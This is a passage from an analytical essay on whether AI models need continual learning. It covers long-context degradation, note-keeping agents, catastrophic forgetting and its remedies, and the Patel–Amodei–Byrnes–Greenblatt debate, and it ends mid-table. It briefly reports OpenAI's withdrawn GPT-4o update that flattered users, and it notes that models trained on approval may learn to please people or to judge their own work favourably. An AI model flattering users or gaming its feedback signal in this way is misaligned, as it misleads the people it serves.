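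Truncation probably explains some of GPT‑5.2's drop. OpenAI limited its input to 400,000 tokens, and Huang and colleagues cut the middle out of any input that exceeded a model's limit. Gemini accepts a million tokens, so truncation explains little of its drop.

Problems also appear at much shorter lengths. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models on documents of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and the median model lost 10.4 points of accuracy from the shorter length to the longer. Most models also invented answers more often, with GLM 4.5 Air's rate rising from 3.4% to 12.4%. One model lost no accuracy, so the decline isn't inevitable.

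How well a model handles long inputs depends on the difficulty of the task as well as the length of the input. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), leading models such as GPT‑5.4 and Opus 4.6 did well on several of the simpler tasks with inputs of 128,000 tokens or more, but their scores collapsed as the tasks got harder.

When Patel raised this kind of degradation, Amodei said it may occur when a company trains a model on short inputs and then sells it for use on long ones. That could explain part of the pattern, which longer training inputs would then fix, but it doesn't obviously explain why the same model keeps one ability at a million tokens and loses another.

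### Notes that the model writes for itself

A system can also keep most of its knowledge outside the input and add only what the current task needs. In retrieval, software usually splits documents into passages, finds those most similar to the request and copies them into the input. Agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, can also write files and search them later.

The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes combining the two. After each task, the model would write short memories that always stay in its input, plus detailed documentation that it could open when needed. In the essay's example, a model with a million-token input reserves half for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories for each, the other half fills up in 50 days. The video company does only about 200 interviews a year, so at 1,000 tokens per interview, filling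 that half would take two and a half years.

Some evidence suggests that such notes help. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested agents on chains of tasks in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and then applying it to an email. One agent, based on a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, kept a playbook of lessons from earlier attempts. On three-step chains, the playbook raised its success rate from 32.4% to 46.5%. It also helped on longer chains, but at ten steps the success rate was close to zero with or without it.

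Anthropic reported in 2025 that a memory tool, combined with automatic removal of old material from the input, improved performance by 39% on its own test of search agents. Removing old material alone improved performance by 29%, so much of the benefit came from shortening the input.

Leaving the weights unchanged does not prevent forgetting, however. In another experiment in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, a method called GEPA repeatedly rewrote a model's instructions as it worked on tool use, then financial questions, then biology. Performance on the financial questions rose by almost 40% during that stage, but nearly all of the gain disappeared after the biology stage because GEPA had rewritten the same instructions to suit biology.

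Rewriting notes can also destroy them. The 2025 paper that introduced ACE, the playbook method, describes a model that had built up 18,282 tokens of notes and was getting 66.7% of tasks right. At the next update, the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens, and its score fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it got with no notes. ACE avoids this by adding and removing separate entries instead of rewriting the whole file.

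*Prosaic Continual Learning* attributes such failures to the difficulty of writing a useful memory. A model has to work out what it knows that a fresh copy would not, and how that copy will react to the note. The essay suggests teaching this by RL. One copy would do a task and write notes, other copies would use those notes on further tasks, and the reward would depend on how well all the copies did. Some of the further tasks should be unrelated to the first, so that the model also learns when to ignore a note. This is a plausible extension of current training, but the essay presents it as an untested sketch.

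In a comment on the essay, a reader recommends recursive language models, which treat a long input as a file. The model writes short programs to search the file and can send parts of it to copies of itself. According to the reader's summary of the research, this greatly improved results on long inputs at about the same median cost with GPT‑5, but took several times as long.

Notes have practical advantages over changes to the weights. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that an operator can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful lesson from the weights. Notes also carry over to the next model, whereas a company that had trained its own copy would have to repeat the training whenever it upgraded.

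### Why new training damages old skills

Changing the weights avoids the limits on input length, but it risks catastrophic forgetting. A network with only two weights is enough to show why. Suppose it predicts how many seconds of silence to leave after a question:

silence = w₁ + w₂ · a

where a is 1 for an advertisement and 0 for an interview. Both weights start at zero. The company first trains the network on interviews, which should have two seconds of silence. Training raises w₁ to 2 and leaves w₂ at 0, since w₂ has no effect on interviews.

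Next, the company trains the network only on advertisements, which should get one second. The network predicts two. Both weights contributed equally to the error, so training lowers each by half a second, to 1.5 and −0.5. The prediction for advertisements is now right, but interviews get 1.5 seconds instead of 2. Weights of 2 and −1 would have been right for both, but nothing in the advertisements indicated that w₁ had to stay at 2.

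Replay, the simplest remedy, mixes old examples with the new ones. If the company includes some interviews in the second round, only 2 and −1 fit everything, so training ends there. Replay requires access to the old data and some extra computation, though often not much. Adam Ibrahim and colleagues reported in 2024 that they continued pretraining a language model with 10 billion weights on a second English corpus, with 5% of the first mixed in. It ended up about as good as a model trained on both from the start. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues, 2026) found that a small share of replay is a better use of compute than a larger model, but a large share is not.

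When the old data is unavailable, a developer can protect the weights that mattered most to it. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind introduced elastic weight consolidation in 2017. While the network learns task B, it minimises

L = L_B + Σᵢ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ\*)²

L_B is the loss on the new task, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θᵢ\* is its value after task A. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, estimates how much the network's answers on task A depend on that weight. The constant λ sets how strongly to protect the old task. In the silence example, F is positive for w₁ and zero for w₂, because w₂ never affected the network's answers on interviews. Only changes to w₁ are penalized, so the weights settle at 2 and −1 without further training on interviews.

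The method works less well in a large network, because the weights depend on one another and the formula treats each one separately. Kirkpatrick's team used it to teach one network ten Atari games in turn. The network forgot far less than usual but still played worse than ten separate networks. For a language model, "task A" is also everything in its pretraining, which leaves few weights free to change.

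### Larger pretrained models forget less

Much of this research used small networks trained from random weights. In 2022, Vinay Ramasesh, Aitor Lewkowycz and Ethan Dyer at Google tested whether size and pretraining made a difference. They trained image classifiers on one group of categories, then on another, and measured how much accuracy the classifiers lost on the first group. Pretrained networks forgot much less than networks trained from scratch, and the advantage grew with network size and the amount of pretraining data. Making a network larger helped far less without pretraining. In large pretrained networks, the internal representations of different categories overlapped less, so an update for one category disturbed the others less.

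*What are the real problems of continual learning?* makes a related argument from how companies build language models. A model goes through pretraining, mid-training, fine-tuning and several kinds of RL, each with very different data, and this could not work if every stage erased what the model learned in the one before. The essay also cites evidence that skills a network seems to have lost often survive in its earlier layers, and that retraining the output layers can recover them fairly easily.

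This result suggests that general pretraining can support task-specific learning, though the two are usually debated as alternatives. If large-scale pretraining helps a model forget less when it learns something new, a developer who wants a model to keep learning during use has a reason to pretrain it first. But the benefit isn't guaranteed. When Yun Luo and colleagues fine-tuned language models on a series of tasks in 2023, models with 7 billion weights forgot more than models with 1 billion. They suggest that the larger models may have had more to lose.

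### Networks that stop learning

A network can keep its old skills and still fail at continual learning if it becomes worse at acquiring new ones. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues demonstrated this loss of plasticity in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a network on a long series of small tasks, each requiring it to tell apart two categories of ImageNet photographs. It got 89% right on an early task but only 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a linear classifier. The later tasks were no harder, so the earlier training must have made the network less able to learn.

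This happened partly because many of the network's units had stopped responding to any input and its weights had grown large. The team's remedy, continual backpropagation, scores each unit by how much it contributes to the layers above. It occasionally replaces one of the lowest-scoring units with a new one that has random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so the replacement doesn't disturb what the network already does. With this change, the network kept learning throughout the series.

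It is unclear how serious the problem is for language models. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* notes that common techniques such as weight decay and normalisation reduce it, and that some researchers blame abrupt switches between tasks, which may not occur in real experience. The pretrained models that Hernandez and colleagues found slow to adapt to Python may have had the same problem, but they were tiny.

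### Newer ways to change the weights

How a model learns a new task also affects how much it forgets. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal at MIT compared fine-tuning with RL. When both methods performed equally well on the new task, RL did less damage to old skills. They argue that this is because a task usually has many acceptable answers, and fine-tuning pulls the model towards whichever ones are in the dataset, even if they are far from what it would have said. RL strengthens acceptable answers that the model already gives sometimes, so the model ends up closer to where it started.

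They measured that distance, on the new task, as

KL = Σ p(y) · log(p(y)/q(y))

where p(y) is the original model's probability of answer y and q(y) is the updated model's. In a small image experiment, this one number accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, and with language models for 71%. When the team built a fine-tuning dataset from the acceptable answers closest to the original model's, fine-tuning forgot even less than RL. The advantage therefore comes from staying close to the old behaviour, and a developer might get it without rewards. RL also has the weakness described earlier, that it cannot reward an answer the model never gives.

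Another approach limits which weights can change. Jessy Lin and colleagues added a large memory to a language model with 1.3 billion weights, divided into slots of which each token uses only a few. To teach the model new facts, they updated just the slots that those facts used much more than ordinary pretraining text did. They measured forgetting on a separate set of factual questions:

| Method of learning the new facts | Drop in score on the old questions |
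|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 89% |
| Low-rank adaptation | 71% |
| Updating selected memory slots | 11% |

All three learned the new facts about equally well. This is one of the clearest recent results on forgetting, but short facts are much easier to isolate than a skill such as editing.

Self-adapting language models, which Adam Zweiger, Pari and colleagues introduced in 2025, write their own training material. The model reads a passage, writes notes and implications, and trains on them. An RL stage rewards the notes that best help the updated model answer questions without the passage. Training on the passage alone raised the share of questions answered correctly only from 32.7% to 33.5%. Using the model's own notes after RL raised it to 47.0%, slightly more than using notes by the much larger GPT‑4.1. But when the model learned many passages one after another, it gradually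 forgot the earlier ones. The RL stage is also slow, because judging each set of notes means training a copy of the model, which took 30 to 45 seconds.

Google's Nested Learning project, also from 2025, changes the network's design. In its experimental model, Hope, some parts change quickly with new text while others change slowly and keep older knowledge. At 1.3 billion weights, Hope averaged 57.2 on standard language tests, compared with 52.3 for a transformer and 56.8 for Titans, an earlier Google design. These scores show that such a network can be a good language model, but they are weak evidence of whether it would still be improving after six months at the video company.

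*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tested eight methods on the same model with 8 billion weights and found that none was best at everything. In self-distillation, the model learns each new task while training also pulls it towards its own previous answers. This was the only method that finished a series of tool use, finance and biology tasks at or above its starting score on all three. But it did badly when the right answers changed. In a test based on monthly copies of Wikipedia, as the model learned facts that had changed between copies, its score on facts that had not changed fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, where 1 is perfect. RL handled these updates better, but it failed at predicting share prices from company reports, where rewards often depend on luck.

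The video company would face both kinds of change. When the host changes his mind about introductions, the company's model should drop the old rule completely but keep most of what it has learned about editing. A method that preserves old knowledge well may preserve that rule too.

### Products that learn from their users

Some companies already retrain models on user behaviour, though they pool the data across customers. Besides Composer, Cursor makes a model called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit. In September 2025 it said Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day. Cursor rewarded suggestions that users accepted, penalised those they rejected, and released new versions several times a day. One version made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

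This works well because each suggestion gets a clear response within seconds, and there are hundreds of millions of them. OpenAI had a worse result in April 2025, when it updated GPT‑4o partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The new version flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company concluded that adding the ratings had weakened another training signal that kept flattery in check. An editing model that learned only from the host's approval might similarly learn to leave in all his jokes because he approves of those videos.

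### Would a textbook in the input be enough?

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and theories of how the brain learns, argues that no amount of input can replace changing the weights. He expects that a model given a giant textbook in its input on a new field of science, unlike anything in its training data, would be unable to understand, criticise or extend the field. In the discussion under his essay, he describes a version that researchers could try. They would train a model on text with every trace of linear algebra removed, then give it linear algebra textbooks and ask it difficult questions that the books do not answer directly.

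His reason is that the concepts depend on one another. A reader can't understand eigenvectors without matrix multiplication, or matrix multiplication without matrices. Within a transformer, information only moves upwards through the layers, so when the model processes a new token, its lower layers can't use what the upper layers computed for earlier ones. For each new token, it has to rebuild all the concepts within a fixed number of layers. A student who spends weeks on the same books, by contrast, changes her brain as she learns, until she understands the word "eigenvector" at a glance.

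Byrnes accepts that in-context learning can imitate a small amount of real learning. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2022 that a transformer layer can do the equivalent of about one step of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights in training. A model with 80 layers might therefore perform about 80 steps, whereas game-playing systems such as AlphaZero trained for hundreds of thousands of steps.

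The strongest reply is that a model can both read and write. Each token it writes is fed back into the bottom layer, so conclusions from the top layers can return there as text. One commenter suggested that a model could write itself a good explanation of a matrix and then build on it. Byrnes answered that this only lengthens the textbook, which the model still reads with the same weights. The commenter conceded that current models are bad at explaining new ideas to themselves, but thought RL might teach them to do it, though inefficiently.

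The exchange weakens one part of Byrnes's argument. A model that writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning is not limited to 80 steps in a row, since each token can build on the last. But the model is still limited by how much information the text can carry. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits, while the layer that produced it used thousands of numbers. Only an experiment can settle how much that matters for learning a new science, and Byrnes says nobody has run his proposed experiment.

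The closest evidence may come from Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 a grammar of about 500 pages, a word list and some translated sentences. The model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found, with other models, that nearly all the benefit came from the book's translated examples and hardly any from its explanations of the grammar. Byrnes's argument would predict that models learn from examples and not from explanations, and the near-perfect scores for labelled examples in *ATLAS* are consistent with this. Kalamang is also an easier case than a new science, because it shares basic categories such as nouns and verbs with languages the model already knows.

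Amodei thinks a model learns about as much from the million words in its context as he would in the days or weeks it would take him to read them, though he told Patel that in-context learning is "a little weaker" than learning on the job. His best example is programming. Patel had suggested that coding is unusual because the code serves as an external memory, and said he didn't know how many other jobs have one. Amodei answered that a model can then get from its input what a new engineer might need six months to learn. This doesn't resolve Patel's doubt about other jobs, since an editor's knowledge of the host's taste isn't recorded the way code is.

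The comparison with weeks of learning also measures how much a person could read, not how much they would learn. A 200,000-word mathematics textbook takes a day or two to read aloud and perhaps a year to master. Amodei's equivalence is fair for facts and preferences, which a reader can use immediately, but much too generous for subjects that require practice.

*Prosaic Continual Learning* separates these cases. It claims that notes and long inputs can supply the information a job requires, while gains in ability will come from the next generation of models, which inherits the notes. This concedes a good deal to Byrnes, and the remaining disagreement is about how often work requires concepts that no model has yet. One of Byrnes's critics thinks that even automating AI research might require few new concepts, because the field already has well-developed ideas to build on. Learning the host's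 taste in pauses and jokes doesn't require any, so the video company can probably rely on notes if someone writes down his preferences.

### The case for never stopping

Sutton and Javed think saving notes for a frozen model is inadequate because, under their big world hypothesis, an agent's knowledge is always approximate and needs constant updating. They also call synthetic data "a big mistake", which follows from the same hypothesis, since a simulator is smaller than the world it imitates. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that LLMs represent roughly a quarter of intelligence.

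Continuing to learn can help even when the world doesn't change. In 2007 Sutton, Anna Koop and David Silver studied small programs for playing Go on a five-by-five board. A program that kept adjusting its weights to the current position played better than one with the best fixed weights, even though the rules of Go never change. The program was too simple to evaluate every position well, so it did better by temporarily specialising in the positions it currently faced.

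This is good evidence that a limited learner can gain from constant adjustment, but weaker evidence that the adjustment has to be in the weights. A language model also specialises in whatever is in its input, and because it is far larger, it has less need to specialise. Sutton's argument counts against current models only if there are things worth learning that the input can't hold, and Byrnes also claims that there are.

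Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Their target is a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning, stays coherent and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory and draws up to 700 watts. Storing a trillion weights at one byte each takes 13 of these chips, which together can draw about 9,000 watts, about 450 times the target.

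The published demonstrations use much smaller networks than Oak Lab wants. The largest network in the *Nature* study was an image classifier with about 11 million weights, around 90,000 times fewer than Oak Lab's goal. Javed's published work includes methods that let small networks learn from every moment of experience as it arrives, tested on problems such as predicting rewards in Atari games.

Sutton also says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The ImageNet experiment doesn't establish that, because Dohare and colleagues scored the network only on the task it was currently learning. Replacing the least useful units may well protect the useful ones, but to measure forgetting, researchers would have to retest the network on the first task after it had learned the 2,000th.

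## Do comparisons with human learning predict what AI systems can do?

Byrnes compares a model that reads a textbook with a student who reads it, and Oak Lab based its 20-watt target on the human brain. Patel also compares AI with people, but he ends with a claim about the labour market that events can confirm or refute.

### Patel's argument

Patel set out his argument in June 2025, in an essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) website, and developed it that December. It has three steps:

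1. People are valuable workers mainly because they pick up the context of a job without anyone building a training programme for them.
2. Models do not pick it up.
3. So models cannot replace most workers.

*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) supports the first step with a conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher at a dinner. The biologist thought AI would struggle with part of her work, which was to look at slides and decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher answered that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it.

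Patel doesn't doubt that. He objects that it would be too much work to do again and again. The classifier would suit the way one laboratory prepares its slides, so the next laboratory would need its own, and by then the biologist would have another small judgement to make. Patel thinks workers do a hundred things a day that need judgement and knowledge of the job, and that these things change from day to day.

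His evidence for the second step comes from his own work. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get LLMs to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays, and he rated them five out of ten. A model could improve within a session, making good suggestions for the next paragraph of an essay after he had rewritten a few bad ones, but it lost that understanding when the session ended. His video editors remembered what they noticed about him and his audience, and nobody had to build an RL environment for each part of their work.

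Patel compares improving a prompt to teaching the saxophone to one student after another. One student tries to play, makes a mistake and leaves. The next, who has never touched the instrument, reads notes on what went wrong and tries to play Charlie Parker.

The first two steps support the conclusion only if nothing else can give a model the context of a job cheaply enough. Suppose a laboratory pays $2,000 to train one classifier. If a job contains a hundred such tasks, automating it costs $200,000, and the biologist is the better deal. If a coding agent could build each classifier for $20, the total would be $2,000, and it wouldn't matter to the laboratory that the agent learns nothing like a person. Patel considers a version of this, in which a model invents practice problems for itself after some general feedback. He thinks it sounds very hard to build and doubts that it would work for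 every kind of task.

### What a comparison with people can establish

People who compare models with humans may be claiming that efficient learning is possible, that it is necessary, or that human learning shows where models will fail. The history of flight has examples of all three. Birds proved that something heavier than air could fly. Many inventors wrongly assumed that a flying machine would also have to flap its wings. And in 1888 the geologist Joseph LeConte predicted that inventors would fail, arguing that nature had never got an animal much heavier than fifty pounds into the air, so a practical flying machine was impossible.

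People learn new jobs from a few months of experience, so the human comparison is hard to dispute as proof that such learning is possible. Patel's long-term optimism depends only on this and the fact that developers can copy software. He imagines agents that learn different jobs and then merge what they have learned, which people cannot do, and he expects such systems within a decade or two.

His short-term pessimism depends on the much stronger claim that models need to learn as people do. Sutton's insistence that learning must never stop and Byrnes's argument that no input can replace a change to the weights depend on the same claim. A single system that held down a range of ordinary jobs with fixed weights would refute all three.

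Comparisons with human learning have a poor record of predicting where models will fail, and Patel gives a good example. He says that if someone had shown him Gemini 3, Google's leading model of late 2025, back in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. People who can pass hard exams and reason aloud can usually do an office job, but models can do the first two without being able to do the third. Patel concludes that intelligence and labour involve more than he had realised, and he expects to conclude the same in 2030. That is reasonable, but it weakens his own argument, because if thinking about people misled him about which abilities were enough for a job, it could also mislead him about which ones a job requires.

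### Aircraft do not flap their wings

In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argues that continual learning as Patel describes it doesn't matter for the path AI is on. He expects researchers to solve it eventually, but thinks the result will be a new type of AI rather than a better LLM. *do we need models to be continuous learners?*, a blog post about the exchange, sums up his view by comparing AI to a Boeing 747. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* makes the same comparison and explains that engineers did not have to work out how to flap wings, because powerful engines and large fixed surfaces were enough for flight.

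The comparison with aircraft, which fly without flapping their wings, is a good answer to anyone who insists that a model must change its weights as a brain changes its synapses. But Patel wants to tell a model what was wrong with a clip and have it choose better ones next month, which is closer to asking an aircraft to stay in the air than asking it to flap. Answering him therefore requires a substitute for weight changes that produces the same improvement, just as fixed wings keep an aircraft up without flapping.

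Lambert thinks further scaling will instead produce something "indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free", as Transformer quotes him. He is forecasting that the ability to learn on the job will arrive without special effort, not claiming that it is unnecessary. The success of aircraft gives no reason to believe that forecast. Aircraft also lack some of the abilities of birds, such as landing on a branch, and some jobs may consist largely of tasks that require the human abilities AI systems lack.

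### A difference of degree

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, agreed with much of the Dwarkesh Podcast essay in a reply that June. He too thought learning on the job was very useful, and he doubted that companies could automate office work on a massive scale without further progress. But he rejected Patel's view that RL differs in kind from human learning.

Greenblatt says people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting a great deal in response. Sometimes a colleague points it out, and sometimes they judge the result themselves. A developer could apply RL to a model in the same way, using both outside feedback and the model's own judgement of its work. At present this would work worse than it does in people, because models are less reliable judges of their own work, especially once training rewards them for judging it favourably,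 and they learn less from each example. Greenblatt regards both shortcomings as matters of degree and says models are improving on both.

A difference of degree can still be decisive. If a model needed two thousand corrected cuts to learn from one complaint, the video company, with its 200 interviews a year, would need ten years to correct it. The same inefficiency would hardly matter for a coding task that a model can attempt thousands of times in an afternoon. Greenblatt's point is therefore strongest where a model can make many attempts quickly and a program can check them.

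He also thinks Patel chose examples that existing methods could handle. He says simple fine-tuning with a little RL would probably solve the transcript and clip tasks, but nobody sells it in an easy-to-use form. If he is right, Patel's trouble with clips was due more to the lack of a product than to a gap in the science.

Greenblatt thought that something other than a lack of learning on the job was holding models back in most useful work. In mid-2025 they could not match software engineers who had three hours for a task, usually because they got confused or managed the work badly. Later results support him. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts the length of software task that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview completes half the time at 16 hours or more. Patel's own ratings also rose, and in early 2026 he told Amodei in an interview that models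 did perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job of choosing clips. Both gains came from better training, without any model spending months with a user.

The inability to learn on the job may still matter. A sixteen-hour task is too short to show much of the benefit of six months' experience. Patel still hires people to choose his clips, and as developers remove the other limits, this inability may become the main one.

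Greenblatt estimates that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, about as many as OpenAI used to train GPT‑3. He expected developers to reach 10²⁷ operations soon, or more than 3,000 lifetimes. He argues that a model that learned as efficiently as a person, with the same computation per experience, would then be vastly superhuman almost at once. So either efficient learning requires much more computation per experience, or it must arrive late in AI development. Greenblatt expects AI systems to automate AI research before they match the best human learners, which would make human-level learning a poor milestone for judging whether large changes are close.

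Patel finds that order of events implausible. He doubts that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could discover how such learning works, when people have been trying for most of a century. A commenter who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, replies that the systems would only have to speed up ordinary research, so that five to fifteen years of work took one to three. The commenter also suggests that a company running tens of thousands of copies could learn a job faster than a person, even if it needed a thousand times as much data, because the copies would collect the data together. The commenter concedes that this wouldn't work for winning a war, since nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars. The video company has the same problem, because there is only one host.

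### Coding agents and the written record

Amodei began his reply to Patel with programming. He said that some engineers at Anthropic no longer write any code, and that they rarely complain that the model hasn't worked at the company for a year. If months on the job were essential, that should be one of their main complaints. Patel answered that a codebase is an unusually complete written record.

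AI's success in programming is consistent with both Amodei's and Patel's claims, so it can't show which of them is right. Success in jobs with poor records would support Amodei, while Patel needs a job with excellent records where models still fail for lack of experience. He cited a 2025 experiment by METR that comes close. Experienced developers working on their own open-source projects took about 19% longer with AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. One likely cause, according to METR, was that the models lacked the developers' unwritten knowledge of their projects. However, the experiment used tools from early 2025, and the best models have improved a great deal since.

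Amodei said the gains inside Anthropic were unambiguous, and estimated in early 2026 that coding models made the company's overall work 15 to 20% faster, up from about 5% six months earlier. No experiment supports this estimate, and a 20% gain falls far short of replacing the engineers.

Video editing has more of a written record than Patel's answer implies. Amodei expects a future model to study the host's old interviews, the history of edits and viewers' comments, and to question the host and his staff. The edit history contains every decision but few of the reasons. If an editor cut the moment when a guest scratched his head, the model would have to guess whether the host dislikes scratching or the answer had gone on too long. Asking the host would often settle this, if he knows the reason himself.

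Patel has since narrowed his claim. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026), he accepts that developers can create enormous value by training models on common tasks, even if the training is inefficient, because they can spread the cost over billions of sessions. He now puts the limit at jobs that regularly involve problems far from anything in the training data, and he counts software engineering among them.

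In Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, he still says that AIs can't do whole jobs as competently as people if all they carry from one session to the next is text files. This claim is easier to defend than the 2025 argument but harder to test, since people can always find some part of a job that a model didn't do.

### How much less data does a person need?

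The June 2026 essay also quantifies the human advantage. If a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, they take in around 200 million tokens by adulthood. The table compares that with the totals for language models.

| Learner | Tokens | Multiple of a person's total |
|---|---|---|
| Person, birth to adulthood | 200 million | 1 |
| GPT‑3 (2020) | 300 billion | 1,500 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 1.4 trillion | 7,000 |
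| Frontier model, low estimate | 10 trillion | 50,000 |
| Frontier model, higher estimate | 100 trillion | 500,000 |

Patel calls the difference "close to a million fold", which is true only at the top of his range. But even the lowest multiple for a frontier model is very large.

People and models end up learning different things. A frontier model knows more than Amodei does about samurai, baseball and electronic filters, and it can discuss them in dozens of languages. Transformer says that models may hold more raw knowledge than 100,000 people combined. By that estimate, a model trained on 500,000 lifetimes of text would need only about five lifetimes for each person's worth of knowledge. People's knowledge overlaps too much for us to take that figure literally, but the size of the gap in data use clearly depends on what the learner is supposed to have learned. People still seem far ahead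 at picking up a new skill, where breadth doesn't help. Patel points out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and that self-driving systems have needed at least a thousand times as much data, even if we count the teenager's first 16 years of life.

Researchers have offered many explanations. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), the pseudonymous writer Gwern goes through the main ones and finds "none satisfactory".

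One explanation is that words are a small part of what people take in. Patel estimates that sight, sound and touch would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. But as Gwern says, most of that input is repetitive, like the view of someone who sits at a computer all day. Both writers also note that people who are blind or deaf can be as intelligent as anyone else, which would be strange if sensory data were the explanation. A related explanation is that people have bodies. Gwern answers that training on robot data had not improved models at other tasks, whereas language models had greatly helped robots.

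Children can also choose what to learn, and in theory a learner that picks its own examples needs far fewer. Gwern doubts that children choose well. He notes that they watch the same video hundreds of times, and that as a boy he spent weeks making Mario jump into the first pit because he found the sound funny.

Perhaps the brain has a better design or learning rule. Gwern replies that researchers have proposed biologically realistic learning rules since 1949 and none has beaten backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how each weight should change. That is fair evidence against the rules people have tried, but the brain may use one that nobody has thought of.

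Size is the explanation most favourable to scaling, because larger models learn more from the same text. Patel puts the brain at 100 trillion synapses and frontier models at around 5 trillion weights. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives an idea of how much a larger model could help. When a developer splits compute in the best way between size and data, the extra loss from limited size is β/α times the extra loss from limited data. An infinitely large model would have no extra loss from limited size. It could therefore reach the same total loss with less data, smaller by a factor of

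(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

The corrected constants give about 7, and the original constants, which Patel used, give roughly 10. Both are far below 50,000, so size alone can't close the gap under the usual training methods. A different method might follow a different formula.

Gwern has a theory, which he rates "unlikely", that the brain is a hugely oversized network that makes very large updates on a small and varied set of examples. This would make it bad at memorising but good at generalising.

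He also lists contrary evidence. In several narrow comparisons, networks learn about as efficiently as people or animals do. In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues had people play a simple video game and a disguised version in which ladders, monsters and keys were unrecognizable. Players needed under two minutes for the original and more than twenty for the disguised version. Much of their speed on the original came from what they already knew. A network that starts from random weights has no such knowledge, so we learn little about which is the better learner by comparing it with an adult starting a new game.

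If people learn quickly because of what they already know, broader pretraining should keep narrowing the gap between them and AI systems, but if people have a better learning rule, the gap may not narrow until someone finds that rule. We can't infer which to expect from the size of the gap.

### Does the evolution analogy rule anything out?

Amodei explains the gap with an analogy to evolution. Human brains start life with regions that evolution has already connected to the senses and muscles, whereas a language model starts from random weights. He therefore places pretraining and RL somewhere between evolution and human learning, and in-context learning somewhere between long-term and short-term human learning.

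The analogy between pretraining and evolution can't support forecasts, because it is hard to think of a result it would rule out. Models need tens of thousands of times as much text as a child, which fits because evolution was slow. If a new method reduced the multiple to ten, that would also fit, since pretraining would have moved closer to human learning. Quick learning from a prompt fits too, and so does a failure to learn over six months, because Amodei adds that some human ways of learning have no counterpart in models.

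The analogy still gives a reason why a model that learned slowly in pretraining might learn quickly afterwards, so token counts alone don't prove that models will learn slowly at work. Amodei mostly uses it to answer that objection. He calls the gap between models and humans a genuine puzzle, says he doesn't know the full answer, and guesses that the gap doesn't matter. He bases his forecasts on the trend in results as training grows.

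Patel argues that if pretraining plays the role of evolution, evolution should have passed on something comparable to a trained network, and the genome is too small for that. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, but its three billion letters need only two bits each, or 750 megabytes in total. A frontier model takes up terabytes, so people cannot inherit anything like a full set of trained weights.

Evolution could still have contributed a lot to human learning, because short instructions can have large effects. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess starting with only the rules of the game and a learning algorithm, which together take up very little space. Patel himself thinks evolution may have found the right settings and loss functions, the measures of error or reward that guide learning. Adam Marblestone, who studies the brain, told Patel that evolution could also have encoded a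 curriculum for what different parts of the brain need to learn.

Patel's other objection is that, if the analogy is true, a pretrained model should learn later skills with little extra training. An educated adult doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, but developers still hire hundreds of experts for each skill they add to a pretrained model. Amodei says this spending gives models a broader range of skills. Even if he is right, evidence could contradict the prediction that a pretrained model will learn its next skill easily, which is not true of the analogy as he states it.

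### How the dated forecasts have turned out

The oldest dated forecast discussed here came from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. In January 2022, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that some physical facts are too obvious for anyone to write down. For example, if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. LeCun believed that no text explained this, and that even a "GPT‑5000" trained on text would never learn it.

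Two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, told Patel in 2025 to expect reliable computer use by the end of 2026. A user would say "go do my taxes", and the model would find the receipts, chase the invoices and file the form. Douglas separately predicted that someone would solve continual learning in 2026. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* made a forecast for the end of 2026 about software work that is easy to check and needs few new ideas.

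| Who and when | Forecast | Basis | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, January 2022 | No text-trained model will learn that pushing a table moves the things on it | People learn this by watching | Wrong by 2023 |
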